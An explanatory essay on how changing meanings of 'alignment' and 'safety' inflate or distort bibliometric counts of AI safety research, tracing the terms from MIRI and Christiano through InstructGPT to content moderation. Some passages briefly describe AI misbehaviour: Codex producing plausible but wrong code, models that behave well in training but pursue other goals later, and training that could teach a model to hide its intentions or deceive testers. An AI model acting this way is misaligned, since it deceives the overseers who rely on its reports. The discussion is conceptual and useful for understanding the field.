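# How changing meanings of "alignment" and "safety" affect counts of AI safety research

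## What can make a count of safety research rise?

AI safety is a young field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Several groups have tried to measure the field by counting its papers, and their counts have risen steeply. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project that works with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that the field grew 312% between 2018 and 2023. Other groups report far more growth.

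Some of such a rise surely comes from more people working on the dangers of AI, but the count also depends on what the counter treats as a safety paper. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it. A counter therefore has to search for a word or apply a definition. The count can change when researchers start using the word for other work or when the counter revises the definition, even if nobody has run a new kind of experiment.

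### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control, either through human misuse or through the system's own behavior. Many readers of a safety count want to know how much research addresses this risk.

What people call safety research now also includes papers about two ways of training language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Without further training, a model is a poor assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions. In preference training, people or another model rate the model's answers, and engineers train it to produce answers more like those rated higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known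 form of preference training. Many researchers call both kinds of training "alignment", a word that earlier meant the technical problem of building very capable AI that people can trust not to act against them.

A classifier is a program that sorts papers into categories, usually from the title and abstract alone. Some counts start with keywords and use a classifier only afterward. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms by hand, kept the papers that matched at least one, and then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. ETO's *New features* calls keyword searches brittle, since they can miss an important term or researchers can change the words they use. To identify safety research, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles, marked each as safety research or not, and built a classifier to reproduce such judgments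 across a far larger collection, as its *Documentation* describes. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) gave language models written definitions and had them place each paper in a class.

### One paper and five causes

Suppose that in 2019 a university team studies programs that name the object in a photograph. The team finds that it can make a program label a bicycle as a teapot by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Specialists call such a picture an adversarial example. The team proposes a training method that makes the mistake rarer and publishes it as a contribution to "robustness" in computer vision. The abstract does not use the words "safety" or "alignment". Papers like this one can raise a count of safety research in five ways.

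A count of safety research can rise simply because AI research of every kind is growing. Worldwide output of AI publications in computer science rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Suppose ten teams wrote papers on altered pictures in 2019 and thirty do so six years later, because three times as many people work on image recognition. Anyone who counts such papers as safety research will find three times as many, even though nobody has moved to safety from other work. The number of papers included by mistake grows too. A classifier that wrongly includes one ordinary paper in a hundred will include ten out of a thousand and thirty out of three thousand.

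A count can rise because researchers do new work on the problem, which is what most readers have in mind. If an image-recognition team becomes worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and can take in what is on the screen, it might drop its next project and test whether an altered picture on a web page can make such an agent act against its user's instructions. Without the worry, this paper would not exist. Identifying new work therefore requires knowing what the same people would have done otherwise, which is hard because researchers do not publish lists of the papers they decided against writing. It also depends on which problem one means. If the team had instead studied altered road signs out of concern for people in self-driving cars, that would be new work on safety in a wide sense, though hardly on catastrophic risk.

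A count can also rise through relabeling, when researchers use a new word to describe work they would have done anyway. In 2025, the team returns to its bicycles with a better training method, as it had always planned. Its old abstract began with the robustness of computer vision, while the new one begins with the safe deployment of AI. A keyword search for "safety" finds only the later paper, so the count goes up by one even though the research has not changed direction. A classifier only partly prevents this. ETO trained its own with the help of 83 rules of thumb, 69 of which matched keywords, patterns of text or time intervals, so an author's choice of words can still affect the result.

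Authors' labels can also shape a classifier directly. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) trained classifiers to find AI papers in databases that do not label them, using the subject tags that authors had chosen for their own preprints from a list set by editors. If a classifier for safety papers were trained the same way, it would learn any change in how authors used the tags.

All of this can be done honestly. Researchers have to fit a paper to the topics a conference offers. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, lists learning in computer vision and "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", but not robustness. ICLR's newest call also includes the topic that mentions safety. The team could choose either topic in good faith. It also has reason to explain, truthfully, what its method means for safety if a funder invites proposals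 on safety or a reviewer asks why altered pictures matter. The new word may also be the better one. If robustness was always part of safety, the keyword search should have counted the 2019 paper, and the apparent growth comes from an undercount in the earlier year.

Real cases are rarely as clear as the invented one. A workshop series on algorithmic fairness reached its sixth edition in 2026 under the title "Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems". Readers can't tell from the title alone whether this is a new subject or might be an old line of work with a new word in its name. The call that Dieng (2026) circulated was about how the principles and tools of fairness must change as AI systems increasingly reason, which could well be a new subject.

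A count can also rise even if papers are written as before, through semantic drift, a gradual shift in what people use a word to mean. If the 2025 paper kept the 2019 wording, but lecturers and conference organizers had since come to treat robustness as a branch of safety, a person who sorts papers by common usage would file it under safety, though a colleague in 2019 would not have. A language model may do the same if its prompt doesn't define safety. Semantic drift and relabeling, which changes the text of papers, encourage each other. The more robustness papers use the word "safety", the more normal it becomes to think of robustness as safety.

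A written definition slows the drift in meaning but doesn't stop it, because the words in the definition can also change meaning. Researchers in this field often use the phrase "highly capable system," but a system that fit that description in 2020 may look ordinary now. Single words are even less reliable. Silva and Oduro note that "alignment" can refer to human values or to image registration, the task of laying one picture exactly over another. If a team writes that it aligned its photographs before comparing them, a careless search for the word will include its paper by mistake.

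Finally, a count can rise because the people counting change the definition, the classifier or the database. ETO uses a broad definition, under which safety research aims to make AI systems do what they are for in real use, with few harmful side effects. Its list of topics includes adversarial examples, so the bicycle paper counts as safety research. Silva and Oduro use what may be called a frontier definition, which covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This excludes the bicycle paper, because they put the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate class for reliability. They do treat robustness as safety when the system under attack is a language model or an agent, so the paper on web agents would count under both definitions.

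Both definitions were deliberate choices. Silva and Oduro describe their definitions as the main design decision of their study, and ETO says it made its own broad to capture a variety of plausible views. But switching from the frontier definition to the broad one between two annual editions would make the count jump even if the research itself had not changed. Recounting the earlier years under the broad definition removes this jump. The growth rate may still differ from the one under the frontier definition, because the broad definition includes lines of work that may have grown faster or more slowly than the rest.

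Such changes are routine. ETO added new data sources and subject classifiers in November 2023, and updated its data and subject categories again in October 2025. Stanford HAI adopted its current database in 2025. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced a separate page for adversarial machine learning, the bicycle paper's specialty. Since ETO's safety definition still lists adversarial examples, the paper could appear on both pages. If ETO had moved such papers to the new page instead, its safety count would have fallen immediately. Even with a fixed definition, the count can vary because people classify articles differently. When other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles that ETO staff had marked, the two sets of judgments agreed 75% of the time. ETO therefore asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

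### Count and share

A count is a number of papers. A share is that number divided by all the papers in some larger group, such as everything a conference accepted that year. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 3,000 some years later, 90 of them on safety. The count has risen ninefold. The share has gone from 1% to 3%, which is threefold. The two are tied together by simple arithmetic:

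growth of the count = growth of the whole group × growth of the share

or, in the example, 9 = 3 × 3. Silva and Oduro report shares so that the growth of conferences does not pass for the growth of safety.

Measuring safety research as a share of AI research corrects only for the general growth of AI research. Relabeling, semantic drift and a wider definition still raise the share, just as new work does. If 60 of the 90 later papers were of the bicycle kind, and the counter left out all such papers in the first year, only 30 would count under the first year's rule. That is 1% of the 3,000 papers, the same share as in the first year.

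Counts matter as well as shares. In that last case, there are 30 papers where there used to be 10, and if they are good, the field knows more than it did. A count better shows how much safety research exists, while a share better shows how much priority researchers give it compared with everything else they could do. The share also depends on which larger group the safety papers are measured against. Safety's share might rise at one conference and fall in AI research as a whole, and both figures could be correct.

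### Safety research and research on catastrophic risk

Even if every paper were classified correctly, a count of safety research under either ETO's definition or the frontier definition could rise tenfold without any growth in research on catastrophic risk. ETO's definition includes methods for removing racial bias from credit scoring, which may be valuable but do not address mass death or loss of human control. The frontier definition is closer to catastrophic risk, but it also includes filters that stop a chatbot from producing insults and studies of how a toy model represents numbers.

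David Krueger, a researcher who helped found the UK government's AI safety institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the term "AI existential safety" became popular to counter the dilution of "AI safety". Researchers also dispute which risks should count as safety. Silva and Oduro adopt the frontier definition because it determines which risks AI companies act on. They criticize it for the same reason, since they regard anti-Blackness as catastrophic and the definition classifies it as bias.

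Measuring the narrower quantity directly is difficult. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post that counts papers at three large conferences, doesn't score them for relevance to existential risk, on the grounds that language models judge it poorly and human judgments sometimes contradict each other. The abstract of the bicycle paper, for example, would read the same whether its training method will one day help protect a very powerful system from attack or will only ever be used on photographs.

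Counts also miss some research on catastrophic risk. ETO's definition usually excludes research agendas. It also excludes work on indirect effects, such as an article on how large-scale use of AI might destabilize certain types of governments. Counts of conference papers omit preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

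## How did "alignment" come to mean instruction tuning and preference training?

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 about machines that might outstrip human powers and take control. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" only to around 2016, in research on how to keep very advanced AI from taking over. By 2022, OpenAI was using "alignment" for training that made a language model better at tasks such as writing a short story on request.

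### A replacement for "Friendly AI"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, used to call its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that the institute meant the name to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. But "friendly" made it sound as if the only difficulty was giving a machine good values. MIRI wanted a blander term, so it coordinated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment".

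Russell and MIRI never agreed on what the new term meant. Russell used "value alignment" to mean matching what a machine pursues to what humans value. A 2014 MIRI paper called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later used "alignment" for all research relevant to building very advanced AI that has good results in the real world. Bensinger thinks that MIRI failed to communicate with Russell, and that this started the confusion over definitions.

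Paul Christiano, who later helped write OpenAI's best-known paper on instruction following, had been writing about "AI control", meaning how to get an AI to try to do what people want. In 2017 he switched to "alignment" because Bensinger and others at MIRI suggested it as a synonym for the control problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent system that one has built. In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, a meaning now usually called intent alignment.

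These definitions give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to reorder a drug, and the agent tries to but confuses two products with similar names. In Christiano's sense, the agent is aligned but has made a mistake. If the clinic asks it to forge prescriptions and it tries to, it is still aligned in that sense, but it has a bad operator. Someone who uses "aligned" to mean producing good outcomes would call both cases failures.

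Bensinger also counts some work as alignment research even though it leaves an AI just as misaligned in Christiano's sense. For example, an AI might want to kill its operators, but engineers might have made it too socially inept to deceive anyone. Bensinger considers the work of making it inept a central example of alignment research because it helps people use a powerful system safely. But he wouldn't normally count safety research on how to cut an AI off from outside networks, which changes the AI's surroundings more than the AI itself.

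Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that Christiano had given "alignment" a second, narrower meaning, probably unintentionally, and said this was the main source of the confusion. He wanted people to return to the wider meaning, or to say "AI x-safety", short for existential safety, where misunderstanding was too likely. Christiano answered that people at MIRI had often used the narrow sense, and that nearly every problem they discussed as alignment fell within it.

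He also thought a definition based on good outcomes was unworkable. It would count AI ethics research as alignment if that research made the future better, and capabilities research if more capable AI turned out to be good for the world. Since most AI researchers believe their work helps, most could claim to do alignment. Bensinger replies that a neat technical concept is only a rough proxy for the outcomes people care about, and that researchers should keep those outcomes in view. That may be good advice for choosing a project, but someone counting papers can't use it, because deciding whether to include a paper would require forecasting its effects.

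### A model that could do the task but didn't

Most AI researchers took no part in this debate. David Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that many doubted the problem was real or thought it silly to speak of AI systems as having goals. He says this changed with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of text from the internet. The model could translate and answer questions, but users who asked it to often got something else, because the text after a request on a web page is not always an answer. Users therefore learned to write tasks as unfinished text for the model to complete. In Krueger's example, the user types a list of fruits in English and French, pairing "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange", then types "Apple", and GPT-3 adds "Pomme".

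*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the code-writing model Codex, uses this gap to define misalignment. Informally, the paper calls a system misaligned if people want it to do a task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A system that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. Codex can be misaligned in this sense. If a user's code contains subtle mistakes, Codex may continue with code that looks good but is wrong, even though it could do better, because it has learned to produce whatever resembles its training data, where bad code tends to follow bad code.

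This is close to Christiano's sense, but it applies to a system that already existed. The Codex researchers also shared the older concern. They thought such behavior was unlikely to do much harm in current models but expected it to become more dangerous, and harder to remove, as models improved. A highly capable model trained to win users' approval might write code that looks fine even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

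A few months later, researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, proposed a wider definition. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right level of confidence, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids being offensive and politely refuses to help build a bomb.

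Alignment now covers accuracy and good manners as well as intentions. An assistant that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one is incompetent under the Codex rule, but arguably less aligned under Anthropic's criteria.

Askell and colleagues defined alignment broadly to encourage people to test language models in many ways and see how they failed. Earlier researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so most of them worked on specialized systems or on theory. Language models made broader testing possible. The team shared the concern that extremely capable AI would pose a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align current models first. They argued that repeated failure would itself be a case for more research and more caution.

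Their simplest technique was to write 14 fictional conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and place them before the user's input. The model continued in the same style and often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. The researchers warned that a model might learn only to imitate in this way, so that its statements about its abilities would sound honest without being based on what it could actually do.

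### How InstructGPT worked

In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team described the training procedure that did most to spread the new usage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Christiano and colleagues (2022) write that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and so "are not aligned with their users". They blame the training objective, because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

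The team hired 40 contractors through a screening test and first had them write good answers to prompts, the requests that users type. Many prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the system, with a limit of 200 per customer. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because people rarely gave the ordinary GPT-3 plain instructions. In the next step, called instruction tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

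Next they collected comparisons. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. A reward model gives each answer a score, and a common formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

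chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings as closely as possible.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model, instead of the contractors, scored its answers. An algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers could then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

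OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion. This is good evidence that GPT-3's trouble with requests was not mainly a lack of ability. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, so people who knew how to phrase a request could already get part of the benefit. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

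The effects on harm were mixed. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of it by mixing in more of the original training.

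Almost half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text. One example is a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. The paper is thus about both intent alignment, in Christiano's sense, and making a commercial product more useful. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

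Instruction tuning and preference training both existed before InstructGPT. Researchers had developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and then used it to improve summaries. Several other teams had tuned language models on collections of public language tasks, with an instruction attached to each. Ouyang and colleagues describe that work as research on "cross-task generalization" and discuss alignment research in a separate paragraph. OpenAI's work differed from those teams' in more than name. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, while models tuned on two of the public collections beat the same baseline less than 30% of the time. But after 2022, anyone who trained a model to follow instructions could call the work "alignment".

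The meaning of "aligned" is shifting in Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai and colleagues "pragmatically defined" an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They worry that their training makes models aligned only "on the surface", and they hope that a fully aligned model would do its best to write correct code even if the prompt contained bugs, as in the Codex example. In these passages, "aligned" describes how a model behaves or what it is trying to do. But they also compare their models with "an unaligned model", meaning one that has not gone through the training.

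### The name of a production stage

Once "unaligned" means "without instruction tuning or preference training", engineers can call a model aligned as soon as they finish that training, whatever goals the model may have. Some people in the older field complained when companies began calling current models aligned. The usage spread anyway, including to researchers with no particular interest in the older debate.

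*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (February 2023) has a section headed "Align Language Models with Instruction". Its simple example is an instruction to give the sentiment of the sentence "I like this movie." Alignment here means that the output matches the instruction. The same section says InstructGPT's reward model predicts an "alignment score", whereas OpenAI had described it as predicting which answer people prefer.

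A month later, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presented alignment as the remedy for pretraining, the initial training on predicting words, which takes no account of human values or preferences. The survey adopts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as its criteria. It also mentions others, including "inner" alignment (whether a system has really learned the goals its trainers specified), but treats them as essentially similar to the first three, or at least as calling for similar techniques. This claim is contentious in the older field, because someone who fears that an AI could behave well in training and pursue other goals later will not accept helpful answers as proof of what it has learned.

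Work on programming tools has adopted the same vocabulary. *Code Red!* (2025), on harmful uses of ready-made language models in programming, explains "LLM alignment" through Anthropic's three criteria and lists its drawbacks, including delays in bringing a model to market. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) contrasts the incentives that pretraining creates with the constraints that "alignment methods" add. It examines coding models that exploit hints in ways their users did not intend, behavior the Codex researchers would recognize as misalignment.

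In 2026 the usage is common enough for researchers to propose a successor. *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling* (2026) uses "General Alignment" for training that rests on a single overall score, and recommends "edge alignment" when values conflict. For example, if a cybersecurity expert asks for code to analyze weaknesses in software, answering is more helpful but refusing is safer. A model trained on a single score may turn away the expert or help too readily. This is a serious problem with the design of reward models, and explaining it doesn't require any mention of a loss of human control.

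### How common the newer meanings are

These examples can't show how often researchers use the word in each way, but several teams have read larger collections of papers. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) narrowed 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 to 411 papers in machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. Thirteen researchers then classified the 411 papers.

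They found that researchers often use "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably for what an AI should match. But these can differ, for example when a smoker asks an AI for help with shopping. The instruction may be to find a cheap shop, the smoker's past behavior shows a preference for cigarettes, and the smoker's interest may lie in quitting. The AI would act differently depending on which of these it matched.

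Shen and colleagues also propose a framework that widens "alignment" to include "aligning humans to AI", such as research on how people learn to understand, criticize and adapt to AI systems. In the version published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to define alignment explicitly. The review focuses on models' outputs and leaves out their inner workings, so it reveals little about how researchers who study those workings use the word.

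*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what alignment researchers mean by "values". The team, led from Google Research, took 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, sorted them by number of citations and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two people read each of the remaining 94. In 79% of these papers, the researchers neither define nor describe values. In 82%, they use preferences as a stand-in for values, and in 91% they do not say which group's values an AI should follow.

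The 82% figure is weaker evidence about the whole field than it seems, because papers that cite the four influential works will tend to be about preferences. Three of those works are the papers by Askell, Bai, Ouyang and their colleagues, and the fourth is a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The readings are also uncertain. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between readers overall, but the figures they list for fifteen questions average about 70%. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values.

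Smart and colleagues see the missing definitions as a failure, which they may be in work that promises to match AI to human values. But a researcher working on intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, doesn't first need a theory of what humanity values. One paper in the sample, on supervising superhuman models, says explicitly that researchers can prevent catastrophic behavior without first settling the philosophy of human values. Some of the 79% could be consistently using a narrower concept under a name that suggests a broader one.

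Another review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, examined 172 papers, 85 of them in depth, and also concluded that researchers often use the term imprecisely. The essay *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* objects to the idea of a single Alignment Problem because people use the name for a family of distinct technical and social problems.

Jha and colleagues try to distinguish the competing meanings of "alignment" by asking what researchers want to align, and with what, though they did not count papers. Some researchers want a model to carry out its tasks reliably, some want AI in real use not to worsen harmful trends in society, and others want to stop future systems from pursuing goals that lead to a takeover. They place InstructGPT under reliable task performance and call its version of the idea "Alignment as Fine-Tuning". Under their definition of this ideal,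 an AI is misaligned whenever it falls short of the most competent performance possible. The Codex researchers had instead said that a system is not misaligned if it fails for lack of ability. That distinction is mostly lost when a team now says it aligned a model by making its descriptions of pictures more accurate.

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements improves reliability and may limit misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent without any guarantee about its goals. Training a model to write out reasoning that never looks bad may please users while teaching the model to hide its intentions. They grant that some projects serve more than one aim. Filtering the training data, for example, may help against both takeover and social harm while barely reducing the abilities that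 matter for reliability. They show that the aims can diverge, but not how often they do in practice.

### Did newcomers corrupt the word?

Krueger thinks this change in meaning is dangerous. In his account, people invented the term "alignment" to name the hard technical problem of building an AI that one can safely delegate to. After GPT-3, researchers began using the term for getting language models to do what people want. That is different from getting the models to want to do it, because a model may fail simply from ignorance.

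Krueger lists several confusions that follow. When a company says its model is aligned, it can only mean that the model seems aligned, since nobody has a reliable way to check a model's goals. The word also suggests that a model is either aligned or not, though no current model behaves perfectly and nobody knows how close to perfect is close enough. A model that follows instructions well may still be unfit to act on its own with great power, and methods that work on it may fail on a much smarter system that can deceive its testers. An AI can also be aligned with a company that cares more about profit than about people. Krueger argues that each confusion makes the situation look better than it is.

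His argument depends on how readers understand the word, but he offers no survey of them. Some evidence suggests he is right, at least about some institutions. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because Anthropic claimed its training method was value-aligned, a claim no outsider had evaluated. The European Union's AI Act also refers to alignment with human intent. Jha and colleagues point out that the Act's auditing rules don't distinguish between the different meanings of "alignment", although a test for demographic bias has little in common with a test of whether an AI can copy itself without help.

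Christiano had already argued that "alignment" had never simply meant that AI doesn't kill everyone, since Russell, MIRI and he himself had all used the word more broadly. He rejected the idea that one community had a clear term and another spoiled it. He blamed his own community for defining its terms badly and for slipping disputed factual claims into its definitions.

Someone on the other side of that exchange conceded that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but said that the people who used the word had mostly meant that. They saw teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions as capability work. Christiano distinguished between teaching a model to understand an instruction, which improves its capability, and training it to follow an instruction it already understands, which is alignment. By this test, much of what OpenAI did to GPT-3 was alignment, but a good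 deal of later work called alignment is not.

In 2022 he also warned against confusing alignment with its near-term uses. He works on alignment mainly because AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, a risk he put at 10–20%. He still welcomed work on current models, which are misaligned in that they often do things their designers didn't want. But he worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people irritated by this would turn against alignment as a whole. If researchers solve the technical problem, developers will be able to control whether a chatbot writes sexual content or comments on politics, but whether it should do so is a separate question.

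Krueger and Christiano disagree less about the history than they seem to. Krueger says that "alignment" was already used loosely before it became popular. It could mean a community, that community's goal of keeping AI from destroying humanity, or any technical work toward that goal. Christiano is right that the word had no agreed definition to corrupt, and several of the people who applied it to chatbots came from the older field and explained what they were doing.

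Even so, the subject matter has changed. The early definitions differ over what makes an AI aligned, but the people who proposed them mostly had in mind systems far more capable than any that existed. In 2016, a reader could expect a paper with "AI alignment" in its title to be about such systems, but in 2025 it might just as well be about making a chatbot follow an instruction to answer in one sentence. The shift came mostly between 2021 and 2023, in the middle of the period the growth figures cover. We can't tell from the word alone whether the newer work also lowers catastrophic risk.

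### Older meanings and keyword searches

Long before chatbots, machine translation researchers used "word alignment" to mean matching each word of a sentence to its counterpart in the translation, such as "apple" to "pomme". Biologists align protein sequences to see where they differ. A keyword search for "alignment" will find papers on both, as well as papers on laying one picture over another.

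The literature search for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) used phrases such as "value alignment" and "human preference". To filter out other uses of "alignment", it excluded records that mention genomes, protein sequences, time series or knowledge graphs. In November 2023 it still returned 535 papers. The reviewers kept 162 after reading titles and abstracts, and 90, about a sixth of the original results, after reading the full texts.

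Counting papers that use "alignment" in older senses can make growth in alignment research look smaller, while counting papers on instruction tuning and preference training makes it look larger. Suppose a language processing conference publishes 20 papers a year on word alignment, a topic in machine translation. In 2019 it also publishes 5 papers on alignment in the original AI sense. In 2025 it publishes 20 of those, plus 80 that use "alignment" to mean instruction tuning and preference training. A search for the word finds 25 papers in 2019 and 120 in 2025, nearly a fivefold rise. If a reviewer removes the translation papers, the rise becomes twentyfold. If the reviewer also removes the papers on instruction tuning and preference training, it becomes fourfold. Here, the unfiltered search comes closer to the growth of the original subject than the search with only the translation papers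 removed.

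## How did "safety" come to cover content moderation and security?

Engineers wrote about the safety of cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades before anyone applied the word to AI. Around 2015, people who were worried about human extinction started using it. AI companies later used it for controlling what chatbots write and for defending them against attackers. In 2025, the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

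### A respectable name for concern about extinction

David Krueger belongs to the community that worries about existential risk. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he describes the adoption of the term "AI safety" as an effort to make that worry respectable by widening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016.

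Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or clean a factory with methods that are safe only in an office. Its owners can't check every object it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback what they wanted to keep. Amodei and colleagues treated privacy, fairness and security as related concerns outside the five problems.

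A reader could take all this seriously without believing in superintelligence. The same faults would also matter more in a more powerful machine, since one that disables its sensors to earn a reward would do more harm in a power station than in an office. The wider name therefore described a real overlap, but it also suited researchers who had no particular interest in extinction. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, applied the wider label to himself but not "AI existential safety". People who had benefited from the wider term now needed the narrower one to make their meaning clear.

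Some people tried to separate "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". Their short-term group included both self-driving cars and AI ethics (the study of fairness, accountability and transparency), although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger disliked these terms because they assumed that any existential risk was far off. By 2021, when he wrote his doctoral thesis, "alignment" had become the more popular name for technical work on existential risk. He thinks "AI safety" has since become shorthand for that work again, though it also covers a wider set of concerns.

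This is one participant's memory, and he presents the motive behind the term as his own interpretation. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) instead starts the history from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the international standards for car electronics and industrial control systems. In that field's dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By this standard, a self-driving car that crashes is a central case of unsafe AI, and human extinction caused by a superintelligent machine is a recent addition.

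Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one, but people now also use it for online messages, adults' behavior at work and single incidents. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has spread in the same two ways, to new kinds of harm, such as unjust hiring decisions and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as the low mood of someone who spends too long with a chatbot. They think this happened largely because AI systems can cause harms that older machines could not, and they take no position on whether the change is good overall.

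Fearnley and Habli started from safety science partly because it offers a clear definition. A history that starts elsewhere will identify different groups as newcomers. The two histories are compatible because engineers had long used the word "safety", while people concerned with extinction did much to establish the phrase "AI safety", which they chose because it was broad. Even at the start of a count that begins in 2018 or 2020, therefore, "AI safety" already meant more than work on catastrophic risk.

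### How content moderation became safety

Social media companies used "safety" to mean protecting their users. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) recounts how they published safety pages to show the public that they were committed to this. Much of the work is content moderation, which means deciding what people may post and removing the rest.

A chatbot company has a similar problem, except that its own product writes the offending text. Before training, engineers can use a toxicity filter to remove pages full of slurs or threats from the data. During preference training, they can reward the model for declining provocative requests. Anthropic's researchers collected separate harmlessness data for this purpose. After training, engineers can add a moderation classifier, a separate program that reads the user's message or the model's answer and blocks it if it appears to fall into a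 forbidden category.

Suppose a user asks for a racist joke. The toxicity filter has left the model with fewer such jokes to imitate, preference training makes it likely to refuse, and the classifier may stop the joke if the model writes it anyway. Engineers can use much the same methods on a request for help growing a dangerous bacterium. The main difference is the list of forbidden subjects, so it is easy to see why "safety" came to cover both kinds of request.

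*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched AI companies' technical reports and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for words on about a dozen topics. The documents covered seven families of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and China's DeepSeek. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the beginning. Companies also considered malicious use and violent, sexual and illegal content early on, but cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons received more attention only in the last two years of the period. The study counted a topic as considered if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it, so the results show what companies paid attention to but little about how well their measures worked.

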